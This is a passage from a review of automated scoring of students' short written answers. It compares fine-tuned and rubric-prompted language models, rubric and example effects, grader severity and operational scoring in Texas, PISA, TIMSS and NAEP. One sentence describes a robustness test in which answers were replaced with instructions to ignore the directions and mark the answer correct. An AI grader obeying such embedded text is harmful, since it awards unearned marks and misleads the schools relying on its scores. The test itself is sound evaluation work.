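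Fine-tuning on the new tasks closed most of the remaining gap. With 50 scored answers for each criterion, the 8B model reached an average QWK of 0.85, close to the professional scorers' 0.87. Funayama and colleagues fine-tuned this model on all 21 new criteria together, and on 18 of them it matched or outperformed models fine-tuned on each criterion separately. They suggest that a model fine-tuned on a single complex criterion can rely on surface features and neglect the rubric, while training on a mixture of criteria keeps it using the rubric.

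Funayama and colleagues used another 50 scored answers per question to decide which version of each model to keep. A school that copied the procedure exactly would therefore have to score 100 answers per question rather than 50, although it might manage with fewer.

BERT benefited from a first phase of 1,600 answers spread over 64 criteria, but the 8B model gained nothing from the same set. It improved with the full first phase, which had 42,240 scored examples. For BERT, two-phase training roughly halved the number of new answers needed to reach a given level of agreement.

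All of these results come from reading comprehension in Japanese. Every student has just read a passage containing the ideas that earn credit, so many answers probably borrow its wording and resemble the key phrases. Students explaining a phenomenon in science have to find more of the words themselves, and may use the right words to make a false claim. Two-phase training may well help in science too, but 50 answers might not be enough to approach human agreement.

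### What the rubric can supply

Rubric input addresses concept shift by specifying which ideas earn credit on the new task, but it doesn't show how students will word their answers. If a rubric requires "less friction" and a student writes that the block "doesn't get held back as much", the model has to match the two using its general knowledge of language. In ALICE, the middle levels remained difficult even with rubric retrieval. At these levels, a scorer often has to decide whether a vague statement is good enough.

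Human scorers also follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. For example, a scorer would learn from the New York practice answers, not from the scoring rule, that "prey" can imply that coyotes eat cowbirds. A model can learn such conventions from a few scored answers to the new task, which may partly explain why the second phase of training helps.

The method therefore depends on how the rubric is written. "Explains the relationship correctly" is enough for a physics teacher, but a model would have to work out the correct relationship itself. The criterion "States that the electrical energy rises as the cell faces the light more squarely" gives the model a statement to compare with the answer. The BEA Workshop's *First Call for Papers* lists ambiguous and underspecified criteria among the main difficulties of rubric-based scoring. ALICE's creators reduced these problems before training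 any models by having subject experts write the rubrics for knowledge elements and skills, and by improving the wording after annotators tested them in pilot rounds.

Many existing tasks have no descriptions of their score levels. Only two of the six datasets in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* came with them, so Sun and colleagues had language models write them for the other four. This makes old tasks usable for training, but a generated description may not match the rule that the original human scorers followed.

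This approach doesn't suit questions without a sample solution, such as open-ended ones. ALICE excludes them, so its results apply to questions for which a teacher can say in advance what a good answer contains.

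## Large language models prompted with a rubric

A prompted large language model is not trained on a particular scoring task, so a developer can use the same model for every question and change only the prompt. Its agreement with human scorers can still vary. The model generalises well if agreement stays high across tasks, for both weak and strong answers, under different wordings of the prompt, and after the provider updates the model.

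Prompting's main advantage is that a school can start scoring as soon as it has a rubric. The model's training text also covers far more science and everyday writing than any collection of scored answers, which helps it match unexpected wording to the right idea. On ALICE's new questions, GPT-5 mini scored overall correctness almost as well as a fine-tuned model, and three of the models that Tian and colleagues prompted reached a QWK above 0.8 in science. A school doesn't need scored answers to train the model, but it still needs some human-scored answers to test the model on each new question.

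### Two biology questions, level by level

The Israeli biology project shows how strongly agreement can depend on the quality of the answer. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used the 152 new students' answers to the smoking and anaemia questions to compare a Hebrew version of BERT, fine-tuned on 669 students' answers, with three prompted models and a second human expert.

The researchers grouped the test answers by how many of the rubric's ten ideas the first expert found in them. For each answer, they measured another scorer's distance from that expert by counting the ideas on which the two disagreed. If the expert found ideas 1, 2 and 3 and a model found 1, 2 and 4, the distance is 2, even though both found three ideas. The table gives the average distance for the smoking question, then the anaemia question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, received ten examples in each prompt.

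| Ideas in the answer | Second expert | Fine-tuned model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o, 10 examples | GPT-4o, 2 examples | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.12 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 1.50 | 0.40 / 4.90 |
| 2 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.32 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 1.95 / 2.29 | 0.64 / 5.14 |
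| 3 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 1.33 / 0.64 | 2.45 / 1.43 | 2.09 / 0.71 | 3.18 / 2.43 | 1.27 / 4.38 |
| 4 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 1.27 / 0.86 | 2.25 / 2.50 | 2.17 / 2.62 | 3.17 / 3.00 | 1.33 / 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.12 / 0.33 | 1.12 / 1.50 | 2.70 / 2.33 | 2.40 / 2.22 | 3.50 / 3.33 | 1.30 / 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 1.29 | 2.96 / 2.61 | 2.43 / 2.78 | 3.00 / 3.28 | 1.61 / 4.06 |
| 7 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 1.44 / 1.39 | 2.44 / 2.59 | 2.33 / 2.55 | 2.61 / 2.86 | 1.22 / 3.50 |
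| 8 | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 1.23 | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.38 / 1.82 | 1.25 / 1.79 | 0.88 / 2.70 |
| 9 | 0 / 0.25 | 1.17 / 1.12 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.33 / 0.82 | 0.50 / 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.18 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.18 / 0 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

The GPT models were almost perfectly accurate on answers with all ten ideas and did well on most answers with none. On answers with four to seven ideas, they usually disagreed with the expert about more than two ideas. The second expert showed no such pattern, so the partly correct answers weren't inherently ambiguous.

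Constant error rates would not produce this hump. If a model missed a fixed share m of the ideas that were present and wrongly credited a fixed share f of those that were absent, its expected distance on an answer with k ideas would be

km + (10 − k)f

If the chance of misjudging a given idea didn't depend on the rest of the answer, the expected distance would follow a straight line from one end of the scale to the other. For the smoking question, GPT-5.2's results at the two ends imply a distance of about 0.6 for an answer with five ideas, but the actual figure was 2.70. The model was therefore more likely to misjudge a given idea when the answer was partly correct. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that such answers need more interpretation, whereas complete or empty answers give clear signals.

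Giving GPT-4o ten examples instead of two reduced its distance on five-idea answers from 3.50 to 2.40 for smoking and from 3.33 to 2.22 for anaemia. Six examples already gave most of the benefit on average. The fine-tuned model did better still in the middle of the scale, where its distance never exceeded 1.5, but it did worse than the GPT models on fully correct answers. Its advantage in the middle may not come entirely from having more scored answers, since the students wrote in Hebrew, the language it specialised in.

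Claude Opus 4.5 was the best prompted model on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question. On average, it credited anaemia answers that contained none of the ten ideas with 5.57 of them, more than the five expected from tossing a coin for each idea. The two questions share a rubric and their prompts had the same structure, so a developer who tested only the smoking question would have had no reason to expect this. The paper doesn't explain the failure. The prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o, so they may have put Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. That may help explain why GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o.

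The 152 answers were spread over 11 levels, so each level's figure is based on only about 14 answers on average, and small differences between neighbouring levels mean little. Running the two newer models on the test answers cost around $1,000, or about $1.60 per answer for each model, because every answer needed ten judgements, each run three times.

### Answers that many models misjudge

If different models misjudged different answers, a developer could cancel out many of the errors by combining the models. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that were hard for many models. They prompted 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, to assign the five labels from the SemEval competition to answers from SciEntsBank and Beetle.

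They analysed the results with item response theory, which testing organisations normally use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models took the place of the students, and the answers took the place of the questions. The probability that a model labels an answer correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + u)))

where θ is the model's general grading ability, b is the answer's difficulty, and u allows for a model being unusually good or bad at a particular question. When θ + u equals b, the model has a 50 percent chance of being right. If the answer is two units harder, the chance falls to 12 percent.

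The same answers were largely hard across models. Difficulty estimates made separately from two random groups of models correlated at 0.79 on both datasets. Hard answers tended to match the reference answer less well in meaning, to contradict it, or to be unlike what other students wrote. Length made almost no difference. The strongest correlation between any of these features and difficulty was only about 0.3, so most of what makes an answer hard remains unexplained.

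As difficulty rose, the models increasingly chose "partially correct but incomplete", whatever the right label was. They also labelled many hard, partially correct answers as "correct". Cong and colleagues suggest that the models default to the middle label when the evidence is mixed, and that breaking the decision into steps might help. A prompt could first ask whether the answer is relevant, then whether it contradicts the reference, and finally whether it is complete.

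Among the five models the paper compares most closely, accuracy on the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank answers ranged from 2.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 16.6 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Low figures are inevitable because the models' mistakes determine which answers count as hard, so the differences between models are more informative. On the second-hardest fifth of Beetle answers, OpenChat 3.5 was right 67 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B was almost always wrong. All of these models are small, and much larger ones would probably get many of the same answers right.

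A larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, showed a similar weakness in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, by Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026). On SciEntsBank, its accuracy was 76 percent when it labelled answers only as correct or incorrect, and 57 percent when it used all five labels. Kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model was generally lenient and often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct".

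Deng and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each answer. With five labels, all ten runs agreed on 54 percent of the answers, and accuracy on those was still only 64 percent. Many of the model's errors were therefore the same in every run, so repeating the prompt could not reveal them.

The same team altered students' answers to see whether the model's labels would change. Paraphrasing had a negligible effect, typing errors lowered accuracy somewhat, and automatic synonym replacement lowered it most. The synonym result probably overstates the weakness, because in the failures the researchers examined, the new words had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. The researchers also replaced answers with crude attempts at manipulation, such as an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, and the model rejected more than 90 percent of them.

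### When rubrics help more than examples

How much subject content a rubric contains largely determines whether it helps a prompted model more than scored examples do. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini either a rubric or up to five examples for each of three score levels. On two sets of university statistics answers, the rubric beat even 15 examples, by roughly 10 and 8 percent. On six ASAP tasks, the rubric did no better than two examples per level, the worst result in that comparison.

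The rubrics differed considerably in how specific they were. One statistics rubric gives full credit for naming or paraphrasing a suitable procedure, such as a test of a single proportion, and partial credit for drawing a conclusion from an estimate alone. The ASAP rubric that the paper prints, for a reading question, gives full credit when an answer "fulfills all the requirements of the task", which would fit almost any question. Wei and colleagues measured how similar each rubric was in meaning to a model solution, and got averages of 0.61 and 0.52 for the statistics sets but 0.23 for ASAP. With only three datasets, other differences between them could also have contributed, but the explanation is plausible because a model can't apply content that the rubric leaves out.

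Other results also support using specific rubrics. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) found that a structured rubric improved agreement for every model it tested on 1,200 exam answers. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT graded 60 answers by medical students 0.37 to 0.47 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. A rubric written for the question removed the difference.

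Examples can also do harm if they show only one kind of answer. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had GPT-4o and four instructors score handwritten answers to a physics problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. For the first ten answers, the rubric described general levels of skill. For another ten, it was a checklist of specific steps. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement:

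| Scorers and prompt | Reliability on mid-level answers |
|---|---|
| General rubric: instructors only | 0.28 |
| General rubric: instructors and GPT-4o | 0.30 |
| Checklist: instructors only | 0.89 |
| Checklist: instructors and GPT-4o, no example | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Checklist: instructors and GPT-4o, one full-credit example | −0.09 to 0.14 |

The ranges cover four settings that control how random the model's output is. The checklist seems to have helped both people and GPT-4o. However, the two rounds used different answers, and only three in the first round were at the middle level, so the change in answers may explain part of the improvement.

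The effect of the example is clearer, because GPT-4o scored the same ten answers with and without it. The instructors gave one answer an average of 14.5 out of 20. GPT-4o's averages for it were between 9 and 13 without the example and between 3 and 6 with it. For another answer, which the instructors had scored at 6.75, GPT-4o's averages rose from 6.5–10 without the example to 12.5–16 with it. The example was a perfect answer, so it contained no information about partial credit, which was the difficult part of the task.

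Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' examples were more useful because half contained the relevant idea and half did not. They also supplemented instructions that already described the idea, so they could show which answers human scorers counted as containing it. In Wu and colleagues' earlier experiment with Mixtral, examples had the opposite effect and steered the model towards keywords. It is therefore sensible to start a prompt with a content-specific rubric, add examples from both sides of each score boundary, and check that the examples improve agreement with human scorers.

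### Scored examples from another dataset

A school without scored answers to a new question might reuse examples from an old one. Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested a wider version of this idea. They ran GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with six kinds of prompt on S-GRADES, their collection of 14 datasets of essays and short answers. Average QWK was 0.42 to 0.43 for essays and 0.34 to 0.43 for short answers with numerical scores. These figures are probably low partly because the published prompt templates contain general scoring principles but no rubric for the particular task.

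The best kind of prompt varied across tasks. On chemistry answers, Gemini reached a QWK of 0.70 with five scored examples and 0.51 with general principles. On engineering answers, it scored −0.20 with the examples, which is worse than chance, and 0.26 with the principles.

For the transfer test, the researchers replaced the five examples with ones from another dataset. The table shows the relative change in QWK, so a fall of 13.4 percent would lower a QWK of 0.80 to 0.69.

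| Source of the examples and answers scored | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 essays to older ASAP essays | −5.3% | +9.4% | −96.2% |
| ASAP short answers to CSEE | −13.4% | −9.0% | −17.0% |
| CSEE to older ASAP essays | −2.8% | +12.5% | −95.5% |
| Older ASAP essays to short answers | −13.2% | −75.5% | −47.2% |

CSEE consists of letters and short compositions that Chinese high-school students wrote in English. Seuti and Ray Choudhury classify it as a short-answer dataset but note that it resembles essay writing.

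GPT-4o mini's agreement fell moderately in every transfer, while Llama's almost disappeared in two. The researchers think Llama relied on surface patterns in the examples. Different score scales may also have contributed. The older ASAP essay tasks use scales from 0–3 to 0–60, while ASAP 2.0 scores run from 0 to 6. A model that copied the scale of the examples would lose most of its agreement even if it could tell good essays from bad ones.

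Gemini's gains with examples from other datasets don't show that these work better than examples from the essays' own dataset, because the gains were measured from a weak starting point. QWK can't exceed 1, so a gain of 12.5 percent means that the starting value was at most 0.89. In a separate test on the same essays, Gemini averaged 0.952 with examples from their own dataset.

The experiment used only one random selection of examples for each transfer. The paper's appendix also lists two of Llama's results under different pairs of datasets than the main table does. None of the clearly labelled transfers had science answers as the target. The results are a reason to be wary of borrowed examples, but they don't show how well examples from one science question would work for another.

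### Differences in severity

Two scorers can rank answers in the same order while one consistently gives lower scores. Measurement specialists call this a difference in severity. Correlation doesn't detect it, but QWK does. If human and model scores have the same standard deviation s, a correlation of r, and averages that differ by d, then

QWK = r / (1 + d²/2s²)

With a correlation of 0.80, a model that scores half a standard deviation too low has a QWK of 0.71. If it scores a full standard deviation too low, QWK falls to 0.53, although the model ranks the answers just as well.

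Small differences in severity between models can matter when a fixed cut-off decides which answers pass. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* compared GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen (also known as Qwen) on 996 SciEntsBank answers, without naming the versions. Their average scores were 2.16, 2.08 and 1.99 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their scores correlated with each other at about 0.9. With a cut-off of 3, GPT rejected 77 of the roughly 250 correct answers, while Qianwen rejected 125. Lowering Qianwen's cut-off to 2.5 raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 50 to 79 percent, but reduced the share of accepted answers that were correct from 74 to 57 percent. Choosing a different model would not have helped with 89 of the answers, which all three scored wrongly.

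*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models on essays and found much larger differences. On 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the average scores from the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models would have seemed about equally good if compared by correlation alone. On English essays from ASAP, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among trained human raters.

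A developer can correct much of this with a sample of human-scored answers. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can correct. In the worst case, calibration reduced the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56 to 10 percent. It can't resolve disagreements about individual essays. Averaging repeated runs made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

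### Changes in the prompt and the institution

Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning can change how models rank by severity. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the ranking of 11 models stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For the English rubric, the correlation was 0.56, which corresponds to about 12 of the 55 pairs of models switching order. A severity correction estimated with one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

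In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) varied prompts more systematically. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Their 27 prompts combined three levels of rubric detail, three amounts of guidance about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of arriving at a mark. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model, then tested that prompt on the rest.

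Claude and Gemini did best with prompts that contained no rubric, and GPT-5.4 did best with a condensed rubric rather than the full one. This result may not apply to more specific rubrics, because the rubrics here were each university's marking criteria, and broad criteria give a model little to check an assignment against. Psychology assignments also allow many different good answers, unlike a question about why a solar cell produces more energy when it faces the light.

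The best model's QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three. A narrow range of marks can't explain this order, because marks varied most at Manchester Metropolitan. Every model gave weak assignments too many marks and strong ones too few. Averaging the models' marks didn't reliably help, because they all shared this error. The corpus had only one agreed mark per assignment, so we can't tell whether human markers also agreed less at some universities than at others.

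### New model versions

A company that hosts a prompted model can update or withdraw it while a school is using it, whereas a fine-tuned model stays the same until its developer changes it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, four of them successive versions in the same family. All five changes of model changed how severely essays were scored, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched models between two year groups could mistake such a shift for a fall in students' performance. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and the smallest would have needed about 100 essays. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the experiment.

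Updating a model can change which tasks it gets right without changing its overall accuracy. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 12 mathematics tasks by type before and after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It classified seven correctly each time, but not the same seven. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how common this is, but a scoring model's average QWK could likewise stay the same while its scoring improves on some questions and worsens on others.

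Newer versions of a language model aren't always better at judging text. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models at rating search results and found steady gains in some model families and large fluctuations in others. That task is simpler than scoring a science explanation, so the result is only a reason to retest a scoring system after its model is updated.

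The newest models with detailed results on student work in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Corsi and colleagues ran in March 2026. Stronger models have appeared since and may well handle partly correct answers better, but they still differ in how severely they grade. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, used Claude Opus 5 to regrade AI-written answers to 20 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had already graded. The two gave the same grade 81 percent of the time, but the average score was 0.414 from GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.471 from Claude Opus 5. The gap ranged from 0.025 to 0.106 depending on which model had written the answers, and was largest for Claude Opus 5's own, so subtracting a fixed amount from Claude Opus 5's scores would not have made the two graders equivalent.

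## Using automated scoring at scale

Testing programmes that use scoring models for written answers mostly avoid the transfer problem by training a separate model for each task on human-scored answers to that task. People still score a share of the answers. A generic model could greatly reduce the human scoring needed to introduce a new task, but the programme would then need checks to find the tasks the model scores badly.

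### One model per question in Texas

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include short written answers in science for grades 5 and 8 and in high-school biology. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the state scores them. Each new question first appears in a field test, where it doesn't affect students' results. Educators apply the question's own rubric, which awards up to two points in science, and choose sample answers that show where one score ends and the next begins. The state then trains a scoring engine on human-scored field-test answers to that question and tests it on other answers to the same question.

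In the live test, the engine scores every answer. At least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. Some are chosen at random, and others because they contain unusual wording or have a low confidence value, an estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match a human score. People score all answers to the Spanish version of the tests.

Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 (The Texas Tribune, 2024). Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that officials estimated using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

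The state publishes its science results separately from those for reading and writing, which appear in Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. In the reading and writing tests, Texas didn't rely on transfer even from one year's students to the next. It retrained every model on answers from that spring's test and rescored all the answers, so that the scores would reflect how students were writing and how people were scoring that year. Of 9.7 million answers, 28 percent went to human scorers. These are the averages for the 16 short-answer questions:

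| Answers | Two humans gave the same score | Engine matched the final human score | QWK, two humans | QWK, engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the random sample, the engine matched human scores slightly more often than two human scorers matched each other. This comparison is slightly biased towards the engine because an expert settled the final score when two scorers disagreed, which made the engine's target more reliable than a single person's score. About a quarter of the answers in the sample had also been used to train the engine.

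Including the training answers may have affected the result for one grade 10 question. Texas allows the engine's exact agreement with human scores to be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than the exact agreement between two humans. The engine failed on answers the state had kept out of training, where it was 7.1 points lower, but passed on the full random sample, where it was 4.6 points lower. The agency used the full sample in its summary and reported that every question met all the criteria.

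### Human scoring in PISA and TIMSS

The two main international tests of school science still depend on people to score written answers. According to the OECD, which runs PISA, about a third of the questions in this test of 15-year-olds are open-ended. In 2018, PISA introduced a system that scores an answer automatically only if its text exactly matches an answer with a verified score. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses* notes that the system scored about 25 percent of text answers. Because it does not generalise, the system is very safe, but it cannot score answers that are worded in a new way or that respond to a new question.

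Science was the main subject of PISA 2025, and trained people still scored the open answers that required judgement, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. In *Down the Cascades of Omethi*, Zehner, Shin and colleagues (2025) used PISA answers in many languages to test a system that could automate more of the scoring. The system passes each answer through a sequence of scoring methods and stops at the first that can assign a score.

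TIMSS tests mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8. In 2023, computers scored about 80 percent of its questions, mostly with fixed rules for multiple-choice answers, numbers and graphs. People scored all answers that students wrote in words. TIMSS used trained models only to check the human scoring of 16 short-answer questions, according to *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024). Software translated the answers into English, and a separate neural network for each question was trained on 80 percent of the answers and scored the rest. Average agreement with the human scorers ranged from 78 to 94 percent. Where agreement in one country was unusually low, experts reread the answers on which the model and the human scorers differed. A model can be useful for this kind of check even if it isn't accurate enough to assign scores, because an expert makes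 the final decision.

### The NAEP scoring challenges

In 2021, the US National Center for Education Statistics held a competition for automated scoring of fourth and eighth graders' answers on the 2017 NAEP reading test. Teams could build a separate model for each of 20 questions, or a generic model to score questions absent from its training data. The generic models faced a fairly easy test of transfer, because the new questions came from the same year, subject and grade as the training questions.

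The National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023) reports that each question had about 1,180 answers with two human scores, which NCES divided into training, validation and test sets. Another 23,000 answers per question, on average, had one score. Fifteen teams finished, and NCES rejected three because their technical reports didn't meet its standards for explaining the models and checking their fairness. The most accurate entries fine-tuned language models such as BERT, and NCES judged that such methods could be about as accurate as human scoring.

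The generic models did much worse. The best of them matched human scoring only half the time, according to The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo-grader*, which concluded that this part of the competition "was not a success". But the generic test included only two questions, which is too few to estimate how often a generic model would fail. "Half the time" may mean that the models succeeded on one question and failed on the other. The entries also predate the rubric-reading and prompted models that have since done better on new questions.

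A second competition, in 2023, covered ten mathematics questions. Like the first, it included no science. Only one of the ten questions proved impossible to score accurately. The same questions tended to be hard for every team, whatever its method. All but one entry used language models, and the exception didn't reach the accuracy threshold on any question. Cengiz Zopluoglu of the University of Oregon, the runner-up, compared 18 language models on each question, and the model that won most often was best on only four. The National Assessment Governing Board's papers therefore recommend deciding question by question whether to use automated scoring.

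### The human scoring needed for 40 new tasks

For the figures below, suppose a programme introduces 40 science tasks a year and has two people score every answer it uses to train or check a model. Suppose also that a separate model for each task needs 600 answers, including those for testing, and that a generic model needs 50 answers per task to adapt it and 150 to check it.

| Approach | Answers per task | Human scores per year |
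|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 600 | 600 × 40 × 2 = 48,000 |
| Generic model | 50 + 150 = 200 | 200 × 40 × 2 = 16,000 |

The generic model reduces the number of human scores needed by 32,000, or two-thirds. It still requires fewer if some tasks fail the check. If ten tasks fail and the programme collects another 400 answers for each to train separate models, the total rises from 16,000 to 24,000.

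The assumption of 600 answers is modest. Pearson, which has used automated scoring since 1998, told The Hechinger Report that each question needs at least 2,000 to 5,000 human scores, or 80,000 to 200,000 for 40 tasks. The assumption of 50 answers is less secure because it comes from two-phase training on Japanese reading comprehension. A science programme would need to confirm it on its own tasks.

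The saving also depends on how many students take the test. Suppose the model scores N answers to each task and people rescore a quarter of them, as in Texas. Human scoring for each task is then D + 0.25N, where D is the number of scores needed to develop or adapt the model. Scoring every answer once by hand would take N. Automated scoring therefore takes less human work only if

N > D / 0.75

N has to exceed 1,600 answers for a separate model, where D is 1,200, but only about 530 for the generic model, where D is 400. The generic model could therefore make automated scoring worthwhile for a small state or a group of schools that could not justify a separate model for each task.

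In a large programme, the share of answers that people still score matters more. With 10,000 students per task, having people rescore a quarter of the answers takes 100,000 human scores a year. The total is then 148,000 with separate models and 116,000 with a generic one, so the generic model saves only 22 percent.

Reusing a task in later years spreads the cost of building its scoring model over more answers. Texas usually publishes its STAAR questions after using them in a live test, so it has to keep training models for new questions.

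Running the model costs little by comparison. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested five OpenAI and Google models on high-school mathematics answers at Khan Academy, an online education organisation. Judging 1,000 answers on one criterion cost between $0.27 and $6.12, depending on the model and its settings. At those prices, scoring 400,000 answers on three criteria each would cost roughly $320 to $7,300.

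### Checking every new task before use

The first safeguard is to compare the model's scores with human scores on each new task before any of the model's scores count. This is the most important safeguard for a generic model, because it can agree well with human scorers on average across earlier tasks and still fail completely on the next one.

If a model gives the right score to a share p of answers, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n answers is

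SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's measured accuracy is 85 percent on a sample of 150, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The true accuracy is probably within two standard errors of the measured figure, between 79 and 91 percent.

Suppose the programme accepts a model if it scores at least 120 of the 150 answers correctly, which is 80 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 75 percent would still pass about 9 percent of the time. One with a true accuracy of 85 percent would fail about 4 percent of the time, so one or two of 40 such models would fail by chance. The check reliably rejects a model that is right only 60 percent of the time, but it can't distinguish 83 percent from 87.

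The sample is also too small for a rule like the one in Texas, which compares the engine's agreement with a human to the agreement between two humans. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between them can have a standard error of about 4 points. The 5.25-point limit is hardly larger. Texas could apply its rule because it had thousands of answers for most questions.

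The check should also include kappa or QWK and the error rate at each score level, because one score can be very common. On one NAEP mathematics question, 94 percent of answers were incorrect.

The answers used to check a scoring engine have to be typical of what students will write. In Texas, the retraining data consisted mainly of answers that two human scorers had agreed on. According to the Texas Education Agency, this made human agreement look higher than it was, so its report calculated agreement from the full random sample instead. Leaving out disputed answers also tends to make the check easier for the engine.

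A programme should repeat the check when it gives an old question to a different grade. TIMSS scoring guides, for example, give fourth graders credit for some incomplete explanations that show the understanding expected at their age. A model trained on older students' scores could score these answers too strictly.

When a model fails, the question or the human scores may be at fault. In the Carbon TIME science project, an expert reviewed the answers on which the model and human scorers disagreed and decided which score was right. The team then retrained the model on the corrected scores, adding more answers if necessary. If the model still failed, the team sent the question back to its developers to revise or replace. *Using machine learning to interpret NGSS tasks at scale* describes such failures as symptoms of a wider problem with the assessment.

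### Sending uncertain answers to people

Once a model is in use, a programme can have people score the answers that the model is most likely to misscore. Texas trains a separate statistical model to produce confidence values, and in spring 2024, people scored the answers whose values were in roughly the lowest tenth. These made up 16 percent of all short answers, because an answer qualified if its value was that low under either the original model or the retrained one.

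The estimates were useful. The engine disagreed with the human score on 27.5 percent of the low-confidence answers, compared with 12.9 percent of the random sample. Human scorers also disagreed with each other more often on the low-confidence answers, but the increase was smaller.

Roughly three-fifths of the engine's disagreements with people were in answers with higher confidence, most of which no person saw. Excluding the random sample, about 18 percent of the short answers had low confidence, and these would account for about 5 (0.18 × 27.5) of the 12.9 percentage points of disagreement. The estimate is rough because it uses averages across questions, and some of the disagreements were probably human errors.

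Texas also sends human scorers answers with many words that don't appear in the training answers. Human scorers gave a zero to at least 97 percent of these answers on every question, so the rule caught mostly failed attempts and very few good answers with unusual wording. The rule checks only individual words, so it would miss a false claim written in familiar vocabulary.

Confidence values are harder to produce for a new task. With 150 check answers and 85 percent accuracy, there are only about 22 errors to learn from. A programme could estimate confidence from errors on many earlier tasks, but those estimates might also transfer badly to the new task.

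Running a prompted model several times isn't a good substitute, because most errors recur in every run. In Frohn's experiment, repeated runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, but with human scorers at about 0.70 to 0.77. Taking a majority vote of up to seven runs didn't significantly improve accuracy.

### Checking student groups and score levels

A model can pass an overall check and still misscore one group of students. In the NAEP reading competition, predictions for some questions were significantly biased for English learners, though predictions in the mathematics competition showed no such bias. In Texas, seven of the eight two-point reading questions met all the state's criteria for every group in the analysis, but the eighth failed for boys and for English learners.

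Small checks can't reliably detect problems of this kind. If a check covers 150 students and 15 percent are English learners, it includes about 22 English learners. At 85 percent accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate for that group is about 7.5 points, and the standard error of the gap between that group and the other students is about 8 points. A model that was 10 points less accurate for English learners could easily appear equally accurate for both groups.

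Pooling 40 tasks gives about 900 answers from English learners, which is enough to detect a general bias but not to find the one or two tasks where the bias occurs. To find those, the programme has to collect more answers from English learners on each task.

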